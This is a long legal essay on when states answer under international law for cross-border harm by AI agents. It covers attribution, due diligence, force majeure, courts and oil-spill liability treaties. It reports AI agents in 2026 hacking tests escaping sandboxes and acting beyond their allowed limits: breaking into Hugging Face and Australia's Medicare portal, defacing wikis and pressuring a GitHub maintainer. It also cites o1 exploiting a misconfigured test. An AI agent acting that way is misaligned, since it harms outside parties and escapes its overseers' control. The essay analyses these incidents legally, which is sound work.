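A regulator can punish a company for an AI accident, but only another state can hold a foreign government responsible for one. That state must show that the conduct is attributable to the government and that it breached an international obligation. If a private company ran the AI system, the claim usually fails because the company's conduct can't be attributed to the government. If a government agency ran it, attribution is easy, but it is hard to find an obligation that the agency broke.

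### What the claiming state must show

Under article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of them as binding custom. The obligations themselves come from other sources, such as treaties. If a fisheries treaty bans trawling in a bay, the articles determine whether a particular trawler's conduct counts as the state's and what the state then owes.

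Whether the claiming state must prove intent to harm, or even that harm occurred, depends on the obligation. A state that promises to pass a law and doesn't has broken its promise, even if nobody was hurt. A state also cannot use its own law as an excuse, so a government could not defend an AI agent's break-in abroad by showing that its computer crime law permitted it.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

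Under article 4, the conduct of every state organ is attributable to the state. Organs include ministries, courts, the police and town councils. This applies even when the organ was doing something commercial, although that matters a great deal when a victim sues a foreign state in a national court. If a Spanish town council's AI agent floods a Moroccan booking site with requests, that conduct is attributable to Spain.

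Under Article 5, a state is also responsible for bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise public authority, when they are exercising it. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The company's conduct is the state's when its guards arrest somebody, but not when it sells tickets. Article 5 would probably cover a private firm that used an AI system to decide who may enter a country, but only for those decisions.

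Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. How much control this takes was the main issue when Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington armed and paid. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was responsible for its own support of the contras, but not for everything they did. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that Washington had "effective control" of the particular operations in which they occurred.

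In 1999 the appeal judges of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, they had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serb army. They held that "overall control" was enough. Belgrade had to help plan and supervise the army's operations, as well as fund and equip it, but did not have to order each operation.

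The International Law Commission noted that the Tadić judges were deciding one man's guilt and which laws of war applied, not a state's responsibility. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice rejected Tadić's "overall control" test for attributing conduct to a state. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, still prefers that test for armed groups that use AI weapons. She argues that opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. That difficulty is real, but the court would have to reverse its position to adopt the test.

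A private developer's accident normally fails both tests. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, no American official is known to have planned or supervised the run. Government contracts with OpenAI for other work would not change this, because the control must relate to the conduct that caused the harm. The looser test would not help Australia either, because the Tadić judges intended it for organised armed groups and still required specific instructions or later approval for private individuals. Accidents fit article 8 especially poorly, because not even the company intended them.

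The last possibility is article 11, which makes a state responsible for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, the occupation itself became Iran's act. A government does not adopt an AI accident by commenting on it or defending the company involved. But if a company's AI agent copied a foreign ministry's files, and the company's home government took the files and openly refused to return them, that government would come much closer to adopting the agent's conduct.

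### The British tests

In July 2026, AI agents run by the UK AI Security Institute acted against real people during hacking tests. The institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its conduct counts as Britain's under article 4. This is true even though the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the institute's staff designed and ran the tests.

Identifying an international obligation that Britain broke is much harder. GitHub, where the agents did most of this, confirmed to AISI that some of their actions violated its terms of service. Those terms are a contract, and the International Law Commission notes that a state does not break international law merely by breaking a contract.

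The rule the agents most likely broke, if any, is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. British police may not search a house in Ohio without American permission, and many governments think a similar rule protects computers. Germany takes this view but excludes negligible effects. Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty creates no such specific rule for cyber operations. Even under the German view, one rejected piece of code and some leftover files would probably be too minor to count. The agents also did not unlawfully intervene in another state's affairs, because that requires coercion over something the state is entitled to decide, and they put pressure on a volunteer rather than a government.

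A claimant could also accuse Britain of breaching its duty of due diligence, citing the institute's own account. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. But the institute found no resulting harm, and this duty ordinarily concerns significant harm. Canada would have had a serious case if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had shut down a hospital in Toronto.

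### Contractors and shareholders

Suppose Norway's tax authority hires an Oslo software firm to look for Norwegians' undeclared property. The firm's AI agent is supposed to read public land registers, but it breaks into a closed database at the Portuguese registry.

If Norwegian law gives the firm power to investigate taxpayers, article 5 applies and the break-in is Norway's act even though it went beyond the firm's instructions. If the firm is an ordinary supplier, Portugal must rely on article 8, which is harder to satisfy. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally accept the risk that the outsiders will carry them out unlawfully. Portugal would have to show that the break-in was incidental to the job and not clearly beyond it, or that tax officials had effective control of the operation.

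Norway could avoid this argument only if its own officials did not run the agent. If tax officials ran it, the case would fall under article 4, whoever had built the model. Boutin points out in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that buying a model is also a state's own conduct. She argues that armed forces must test the AI they buy and find out how the supplier made it, and that deliberately not asking is no excuse. Her argument rests largely on the laws of war and on human rights, so it carries less weight for software that reads land registers.

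A state that owns part of a developer is less likely to be responsible for what the developer's AI does. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, but this does not make the wiki takeover the conduct of the United Arab Emirates. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, even when the state is the only owner. When Iran's national oil company seized an American company's property after the revolution, a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran on the basis of ownership, because there was no proof that the government had used its shares to direct the seizure. Tribunals have held governments responsible when they used their control of a company to obtain a particular result.

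In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, even though it had armed and trained them as well as funded them. Public funding alone is a weaker basis for responsibility. A research ministry that pays for a developer's computers is not responsible for what the developer's agents do unless it also directs them.

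### Does autonomy break the link to the state?

States act through people, and the International Law Commission wrote its articles on state responsibility with people in mind. Some lawyers therefore doubt whether a state is responsible when an AI system does something nobody told it to do. Jaemin Lee, whose views appear in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), argues that AI may eventually be so far beyond human control that it would be problematic to blame an owner who neither knew of its actions nor controlled them.

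Boutin looks for the human decision that contributed to the harm. When a soldier uses software to see a target better, the soldier makes that decision. An air defence system can fire by itself once somebody has switched it on, so she looks to the decision to deploy it and set its limits. She would often do the same when an operator formally approves each target but has no time to judge the system's advice. She thinks the link between human decisions and the harm might become too weak only for future systems far beyond human control. Even then, she suggests, a court could treat the system itself as acting under the state's control, although she dislikes the implication that a machine is an independent agent.

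In his Verfassungsblog article, Rohit Gupta objects that attribution does not depend on causation, and that Boutin frees the state from responsibility when the system is fully autonomous. The second objection is unfair, because Boutin concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. Gupta also reports a simpler answer from Paola Gaeta, who thinks that a state official's decision to deploy the system is enough, however autonomous it is.

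Those who would hold a state responsible when its AI system acts against instructions can compare the system to an official who exceeds orders. In 1929 a claims commission considered the death of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico. Two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from him, and when that failed they took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that Mexico had given them. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility now contains this rule. Without it, a state could escape responsibility whenever its agents disobeyed, and governments would benefit from poor discipline.

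Gupta replies that article 7 covers the official who approves the system, not the system itself. He is right about the wording, since an AI agent holds no office and so cannot act in an official capacity. But states have long taken responsibility for equipment that malfunctioned, without treating it as an official. In December 1984 a Soviet missile that the navy was using for target practice strayed over Norway and crashed in Finland. The Soviet government apologised and did not use the malfunction to deny responsibility.

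The choice between these theories matters most when an obligation is strict. Suppose Britain's foreign ministry runs an agent to collect trade statistics, and the agent copies files from the Chilean embassy in London, which are inviolable under a 1961 treaty. If the copying is Britain's act, Britain has broken the treaty however careful it was. If only the decision to use the agent is Britain's act, Chile must show that the decision was careless or that Britain failed to protect the embassy. Treating the copying as Britain's act is better, because the ministry chose to use the agent and Chile had no way to supervise it. This also follows the ordinary rule that a government acts through the tools its officials use.

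### Force majeure

A state can escape responsibility if force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control, makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace is a typical case. Gupta expects governments to plead force majeure, or the unpredictability of AI, when an autonomous system causes harm.

A plea of force majeure should rarely work for a government that ran the system. In 1990 an arbitration tribunal ruled on a case about two French agents who had helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. France had agreed to keep them on a Pacific island for three years but brought them home early. The tribunal rejected France's plea because force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility", not mere difficulty. The British institute could have kept its AI agents off the internet,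 since it had chosen to connect them.

Force majeure is also unavailable to a state whose own conduct caused the situation. The International Law Commission makes an exception for a state that contributed in good faith, through something that looks like a mistake only in hindsight, if the event was still unforeseen. Britain would struggle to use this exception because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before the first of the British agents' actions.

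### What the responsible state owes

A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is still going on, and promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for that. To make reparation, the state should first restore what it can, for example by returning copied files, and then compensate for the remaining financial losses, including proven lost profits. It owes an acknowledgement or an apology only for injury that neither of these puts right.

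Britain's AISI has already done much of this without admitting any breach of international law. It stopped the tests, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It says it is also adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

Usually only the injured state can demand reparation for an accident. Zigane explains that every state may object when another breaks an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the basic rules protecting civilians in war, but an ordinary AI accident breaks no such rule. Before a state can claim for one of its citizens, the citizen must normally try the responsible state's courts. A Canadian programmer whose computer the British agents had damaged would have to sue in England before Canada could take up the case.

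### Finding a court

International courts can hear a case only if both states have consented. Fewer than 80 of the UN's 193 members have given general consent to the International Court of Justice, and many attach conditions. Others consent only through particular treaties or for a single dispute.

Britain has given general consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but not for disputes with present or former members of the Commonwealth, so Canada, Australia and Kenya could not rely on it. Neither could the United States, where GitHub is based, because it withdrew its own general consent in 1985, after the court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. Germany could sue Britain if it found an obligation that Britain had broken. Neither the United States nor China now gives general consent, so each of these two leading AI powers can be taken to the court only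 under a treaty or with its agreement.

A state that wins its case may still not be paid. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the warships damaged and sailors killed and injured in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused, and the two governments settled for $2 million in 1992. The United States never paid Nicaragua, which dropped its claim for compensation in 1991 before the court had fixed an amount.

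An injured state that has no court to turn to can take countermeasures, suspending one of its own obligations towards the other state until that state complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and are realistic mainly for powerful states. Most governments negotiate instead. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government called the bombing a mistake and blamed faulty maps and databases. Without any court ruling, it paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and agreed to pay $28 million for the building.

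## Must a state stop private AI developers from harming people abroad?

A private company's accident is rarely a state's own act, but the state may have broken its own duty by letting it happen. International law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory, whoever carries them out, do not cause significant harm in other states. Judges and arbitrators have applied this duty to fumes and sea mines, but no international court has yet applied it to software. Many governments say it covers computers too. The United States and Britain, whose companies and agencies ran nearly all the AI agents that escaped in 2026, say that this is not settled law.

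### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s a private company ran a large lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The farmers had no good way to sue, because Canadian courts generally refused claims about foreign land and American courts had no jurisdiction over the company. The US government took up the matter with Canada instead.

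In 1931 a joint commission of the two countries recommended a payment of $350,000. The sum included nothing for businesses' lost trade or professionals' lost income (United Nations, 1931). In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to have the $350,000 paid for all damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide about later damage.

The United States asked for about $2.1 million more, including interest. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000 for damage to land up to October 1937, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). They rejected the claims for livestock, local businesses and property in the town of Northport. They also refused to repay what the US government had spent investigating the fumes.

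The arbitrators then spent three years on how to stop the damage. Scientists tracked the gas with balloons and aircraft, and found that it gathered above the valley in calm weather and sank when the morning sun warmed the ground. The final award, in 1941, set hourly limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the season, the time of day and the wind. Automatic recorders measured the gas at three places along the valley. During the growing season, if the nearest recorder showed too much gas for 40 minutes while the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its sulphur emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them entirely if the air was still. The United States had proposed a fixed payment whenever the readings passed a set level, but the arbitrators thought this would restrict the smelter unnecessarily. They still wanted Americans to be able to claim for any damage that occurred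 despite the limits.

The Trail Smelter arbitrators held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that lets fumes cause serious, clearly proven injury in another state. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct although a private company owned it, and did not make this depend on how carefully Canada had supervised the company. The case is weaker as a precedent because Canada had accepted responsibility in the treaty and never disputed the principle. A state that does dispute it can call Trail a settlement between friendly neighbours.

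The arbitrators also relied on disputes between American states. In one, Missouri objected to sewage that Illinois was letting into the Mississippi, and the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, partly because Missouri's own towns did the same. The same reasoning would weaken any country's complaint about American AI tests if it allowed similar ones at home.

### From sea mines to the climate

In 1949 the International Court of Justice stated a broader rule in the Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters. It held that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

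The rule has since grown into a duty to prevent harm, mostly through environmental cases. In its 2010 judgment on the pulp mills between Argentina and Uruguay, the court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must pass rules, enforce them and monitor companies. In 2015 the court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the danger to the river there, even though Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. Nicaragua received no money for the road.

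In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly its opinion on climate change. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". The opinion is not binding, as Foster notes, but it clarifies customary international law, the rules that bind states even without a treaty. A state must have laws, enforcement and monitoring that cover private companies, and must seek the scientific information it needs to judge a danger. The court expects more of rich states than of poor ones, but it expects every state to use readily available technology against a risk, though cost and capacity affect how much a state can reasonably do.

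Under these cases, a state breaches its duty if there was a foreseeable risk of significant harm in another state and it failed to take measures proportionate to that risk. The risk depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of disaster can be enough, as can a high chance of less serious harm. The duty is one of due diligence, so the state does not have to succeed in preventing the harm. To obtain compensation, the injured state must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure and its loss, according to HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*.

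Governments have argued about how much care is reasonable since at least 1872, when arbitrators ruled on the *Alabama*, a warship that a private shipyard in neutral Britain had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The arbitrators answered that a government whose laws are too weak has to change them, and Britain paid the United States $15.5 million.

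A Swiss case that the Trail arbitrators cited limits a state's duty to prevent harm abroad. One canton had complained that a shooting range in another endangered its territory. The Swiss Federal Court refused to demand absolute safety, or more precautions near the boundary than inland. A state therefore need not protect foreigners better than its own people, as long as it protects its own people well enough.

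### Does the duty cover digital harm?

The most detailed version of the duty, in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), fits AI badly because it covers only activities that may do harm "through their physical consequences". The commission wanted to keep the subject manageable and to leave out the effects of one state's monetary or social policies on another. It explained that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. A stock of explosives meets this condition, as would a data centre's diesel generators if their fumes crossed a border.

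An agent's commands are harder to classify. If an agent running in Oregon opened a dam in Canada and drowned a village, an American lawyer could argue that the flood was physical but the activity, running software, was not. That result would be odd, because the commission was thinking of things like interest rates when it wrote the limit. A court could reasonably apply the articles to AI accidents that kill people or break things, but the articles probably wouldn't cover deleted files or a defaced wiki.

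The articles are not a treaty, so their limit does not settle what customary international law requires. Walton, in *Duties Owed*, a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argued that the duty behind Trail Smelter was not only environmental. She traced it to the old rule that people must not use their property to injure a neighbour's, and proposed applying it to state-sponsored hacking that falls short of an act of war. Her main example was the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. The hackers destroyed data and thousands of computers, but it was hard to identify a rule of international law that they had broken. Under Walton's approach, North Korea could still be liable for the damage.

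Walton was writing about operations that a state sponsors, but her argument can easily be adapted to accidents at private companies, since the Trail smelter was private. Her claim that the duty covers more than environmental harm is harder to defend. Walton acknowledges that the French lawyer Alain Pellet, a former member of the International Law Commission, found no support in customary international law for liability beyond such harm.

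The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, relies on Corfu Channel instead. Its rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. This duty is narrower than the environmental one, for which the International Law Commission requires "significant" harm that need not be serious. The experts also decided that a state must act against an operation it knows about or should know about, but does not have to monitor networks or take general precautions.

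On that view, the duty would seldom matter in an AI accident. By the time OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, the agents had been gone for a week, so it was too late for the US government to stop the break-in.

Governments disagree about whether even this limited duty binds them. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm. The EU and its member states declared in 2024 that the duty is binding, and the African Union took a similar position that year. Japan and Costa Rica also accept that it is binding. Britain said in 2021 that calling the norm voluntary showed there was not yet enough state practice to make it law. The United States said that year that it had not found enough state practice to support such an obligation,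 and New Zealand and Israel have expressed similar doubts.

Britain's position is awkward because it won the Corfu Channel case on the general rule. If that rule covers any use of a state's territory to violate other states' rights, it is hard to see why computers should need a separate one. But it is doubtful whether an agent that fills an Austrian hobbyist's wiki with messages violates any right of Austria. The argument for a violation would be stronger if an agent disabled Austria's ambulance service.

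### The argument from human rights

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They avoid the dispute over cyber operations and start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard this as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life in human rights treaties, which requires a state to protect people from private dangers as well as from its own officials. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

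One reply is that the precautionary principle may not be binding by itself. Druzin and colleagues accept that its exact legal content is disputed, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to say whether it had become customary international law. In 2025 the International Court of Justice gave it a more limited role, listing precautionary measures, "if necessary", among the things that due diligence may involve.

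A more serious reply is that a state's human rights duties may not extend to victims abroad. Under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, a state owes its duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the United States reads this narrowly. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate case that six young people from Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. Other bodies interpret jurisdiction more broadly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can owe duties to people abroad when it has effective control over the activity that harms them, but the United States does not accept that court's jurisdiction.

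This objection does not defeat the argument as Druzin and colleagues make it, because extinction would kill a state's own residents too. But it means the argument helps least in ordinary cross-border accidents. None of the 2026 accidents is known to have endangered anyone's life, and the right to life does not protect a company's files. Even if a resident sued over the danger of extinction, courts leave governments wide discretion over how to protect life, so a government with a serious testing programme could say it had chosen one reasonable way among several.

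### How the claims over COVID-19 fared

States occasionally admit failing in this duty. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its industry adequately, according to the International Law Commission. The COVID-19 pandemic is a better guide to cases where the losses are enormous and the state of origin admits nothing.

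In 2020 lawyers and politicians in several countries argued that China owed the rest of the world trillions of dollars for COVID-19. Their case was stronger than most claims over AI would be, because a treaty, the International Health Regulations, requires a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Doctors in Wuhan were treating unusual pneumonia cases in December 2019, and the WHO learned of them on 31 December from an online notice by the city's health authorities. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January 2020.

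No state has taken China to an international court over Covid-19. The WHO's constitution offers a possible way to reach the International Court of Justice, but a claimant would have to show how many deaths an earlier warning would have prevented. China would reply that many governments did little for weeks after being warned. The evidence was also in China, and in 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of the virus said that China had still not provided genetic data from early patients or information about safety in Wuhan's laboratories. Calling for an inquiry could also hurt a country's trade. Australia called for an independent one in April 2020, and the next month China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley, officially for trade reasons.

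The US state of Missouri sued China in an American court and in March 2025 won a judgment of about $24 billion. It won only on its claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because state immunity barred its claims that China had let COVID-19 spread. China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment.

A claim over an AI accident would in some respects be easier to prove than one over the pandemic, whose origin nobody has established. A developer's logs can record which agent did what and when, and the harm can be direct, as when an agent deletes a hospital's records. But the logs would be in the state of origin, as the Wuhan data were, and the claimant would again have no court to go to. A country that depends on American trade and defence would also hesitate to press the claim.

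### What the United States could have foreseen

According to the International Law Commission, a risk is foreseeable if a properly informed observer would have seen it, even if the people running the activity did not. The state also has a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous. An activity that seemed safe at first can become risky when new knowledge reveals a weakness.

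When the agents began posting on the wiki in May 2026, some of the danger was publicly known. OpenAI had reported in September 2024 that its model o1 got around a broken hacking test by exploiting a misconfigured part of the test system, and developers had published many warnings about unpredictable behaviour. But there was no well-known case of a test agent harming strangers abroad, and no US official is known to have been aware of the escapes. The government could fairly say that it knew about the general problem but not about this case.

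A state's claim that it did not know about a risk does not fully excuse it. Pemmaraju recounts that in 1989 Barbosa, then the International Law Commission's rapporteur on liability, proposed holding a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. Barbosa later proposed presuming that knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, and many developing countries opposed the presumption. The United States would struggle to rebut it, because a federal centre tests the leading developers' models.

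A claim over the accidents of spring and summer would still probably fail, because the harm was too small. Under the commission's definition, significant harm must have a real and measurable detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. A moderator's lost evenings do not meet that standard, and Australia has reported no loss from the visit to its Medicare portal. Austria could point out that in 2025 the International Court of Justice counted the cumulative effect of many small activities. But the court was considering greenhouse gases, which mix in one atmosphere and harm everybody, whereas the damage to 20 websites in ten countries is a set of small, separate losses.

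Cross-border AI accidents became easier to foresee on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Governments have since learned of similar escapes at Anthropic and in Britain's own tests, and California's lawsuit has revealed dozens more at OpenAI. As of December 2026, governments know that a faulty test set-up can put agents on the internet, that the agents may attack real companies, and that weeks can pass before anybody notices. It is uncertain how severe a future accident would be, but an agent that can take over a company's production systems could also take over a hospital's. The United States could no longer call such an accident unforeseeable.

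The United States' defence would then depend on what it had done about the risk. Congress has passed no law on how developers must test advanced models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. This counts in the country's favour because international law treats the United States as one state. But the duty to report mainly concerns incidents that injure people or point to catastrophic danger, so it would not have covered the wiki incident. The United States could add that its hacking laws, courts and state prosecutors already restrain developers. Britain made a similar argument about its existing laws in the *Alabama* case, and the United States persuaded the arbitrators to reject it.

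The failures of 2026 indicate fairly precisely what a diligent state would require.

| What went wrong | What a diligent state would require |
|---|---|
| A contractor's mistake gave Anthropic's agents internet access that the company thought they lacked | An independent check that a hacking test is sealed off before it starts |
| OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after shutting down a server that its agents had taken over | A pause until a regulator has seen the cause and the repair |
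| OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face break-in to its agents for a week | Live monitoring of outgoing traffic, with an automatic stop |
| Australia learned of the Medicare portal incident after 84 days | A report to the government within days, and a warning to the victim |

None of this requires new technology. The automatic stop would work much like the recorders at Trail. Under the commission's articles, the state would also have to authorise dangerous activities before they begin, apply the same requirement to those already under way, and withdraw permission from operators who break the conditions. Its obligation is to set up a regulatory system and apply it, so it would not have to run or supervise each test itself.

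Developers and many American politicians object that licensing would slow US companies while Chinese ones carried on. International law allows a state to weigh the value of an industry, as the Trail arbitrators did when they let the smelter stay open. But sealing and monitoring hacking tests would cost a leading developer little and affect only a small part of its work. Requiring a licence to train every large model would be much harder to justify as a proportionate response to the accidents so far.

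Suppose that in March 2027 AI agents escape from an American hacking test and shut down a hospital's computers in Linz for a week, and two patients die because surgeons can't see their scans. Austria would have a strong argument that the United States had failed to take reasonable care if it had adopted none of the measures in the table. Austria would still have to show that an independent check or an automatic stop would probably have prevented the deaths. It would also need to persuade the United States either to accept that the duty covers software or to let a court decide the question.

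### Warning the other state

The duty to warn is one of the oldest parts of the duty to prevent harm. Albania's main failure in the Corfu Channel case was that it did not warn ships about the mines in its waters. Under article 17 of the International Law Commission's articles, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and give them all relevant information available. It may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security, but it must still provide as much as the circumstances allow.

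In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within months, states agreed on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires governments to report details including the time and place of the accident, its likely cause and how it may develop. A similar notice about an escaped AI agent would give the model's name, the systems it reached, the credentials it took and the traces it left. With such a notice, Australia could have checked its files in August instead of September.

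No treaty requires this for AI. A state that accepts the general duty could infer an obligation to warn, but it can only warn of dangers it knows about. The US government is not known to have warned any foreign government about the 2026 escapes before the companies or outside researchers did. A diligent state would therefore require developers to report to it first and keep an office ready at all hours to pass on the warning.

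After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from a Chinese developer's test got into an American power company's network, officials in Washington might mistake it for an attack. Chinese officials could call within the hour to tell them which agents to look for and how to shut them out.

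Announcing a hotline does not by itself create a legal duty to call, and hotlines have failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. An AI hotline would also need reliable information from companies that may not yet know what their agents have done. Because it connects only two governments, Austria and Australia, the countries with the clearest foreign victims so far, would still depend on an American company deciding to write to them.

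## How do nuclear, oil, space and other treaties share out the cost of accidents?

For a few dangerous industries, governments have decided in advance who pays when an accident harms people in another country. Their treaties usually name the court that will hear claims and one party who must pay, even if nobody proves that party was careless. In return, the treaties usually cap what that party owes. The oil-spill treaties have worked best, compensating tens of thousands of people who could never have afforded a lawsuit abroad. Foreign victims of Chernobyl got nothing under the nuclear treaties, and states have used the treaty on falling satellites only once.

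### Oil spills

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit rocks off Cornwall, and its oil reached beaches in England and France. A Bermudan company owned the ship, which sailed under the Liberian flag, and an American company had chartered it. Britain and France had a sister ship seized in foreign ports, and in 1969 the owner settled with them for £3 million.

States adopted two treaties on tanker spills, in 1969 and 1971, and revised both in 1992. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organisation in London, administer the compensation. The current texts are in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025).

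Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's registered owner must pay for pollution damage even if nobody was careless. The owner avoids liability only by proving that the cause was war, an exceptional natural disaster, sabotage by someone else, or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigation aids. Victims may not sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer, the ship's manager or the salvage team, unless the party being sued caused the damage intentionally or recklessly.

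The treaty directs claims to one party, which lawyers call channelling. The victim knows whom to sue, and several companies do not each have to buy insurance against the same spill. The owner can still try to recover the money later from whoever was at fault.

A tanker owner's liability is limited to an amount that rises with the size of the ship, from 4.51 million special drawing rights (SDR) to SDR 89.77 million, or about $119 million. The SDR is a unit of the International Monetary Fund that was worth about $1.33 in March 2025. The limit does not apply if the owner caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured up to its limit, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

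If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund pays the rest, up to a total of SDR 203 million (about $270 million) per spill. States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to SDR 750 million (nearly $1 billion). The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year (IOPC Funds, *Explanatory Note*, 2025). The levies due in March 2025 came to £63 million, or about 4 pence a tonne.

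Under the oil spill treaties, victims sue in the country where the damage occurred, wherever the ship is registered, though most settle out of court. Fishermen can claim for lost income as well as ruined nets, and seaside hotels can claim when guests stay away. The restaurants in Leipzig that lost customers when the street closed would have been better off under these rules than under German negligence law.

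The 1992 Fund had 123 member states at the end of 2025, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The United States attends only as an observer, because it wrote its own law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989. The funds have paid £823 million since 1978, often in small amounts. After the tanker *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, the 1992 Fund and the ship's insurer opened a local office that registered more than 40,000 claims, mainly from the fishing industry. Nearly 37,000 had led to a payment by the end of 2025.

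The fund also pays when nobody can find the owner. In February 2024 a barge called *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago, and its oil drifted as far as Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who really owned it. Angola arrested a tug connected with the incident, but the tug escaped. The fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5 million) by the end of 2025.

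The system depends on governments reporting how much oil their companies receive. Thirty members were behind, including the Dominican Republic, which had sent no reports for 26 years. When a state falls two years behind, the fund delays compensation to its government but still pays private victims there. The fund's director also worries about the "dark fleet" of old and often uninsured tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions. A spill from one of them could leave the fund to pay the shipowner's share as well as its own.

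### The *Prestige*

In November 2002 the tanker *Prestige* broke in two and sank off north-western Spain. It spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which also reached France and Portugal. Under the liability limits of the time, the owner's insurer and the 1992 Fund owed €171.5 million between them. Spain's Supreme Court eventually put the losses at €1,439 million (IOPC Funds, 2022). That included €554 million for harm to nature itself and for moral damage, which the fund does not cover. For environmental harm, the treaties pay only for lost profits and reasonable restoration work.

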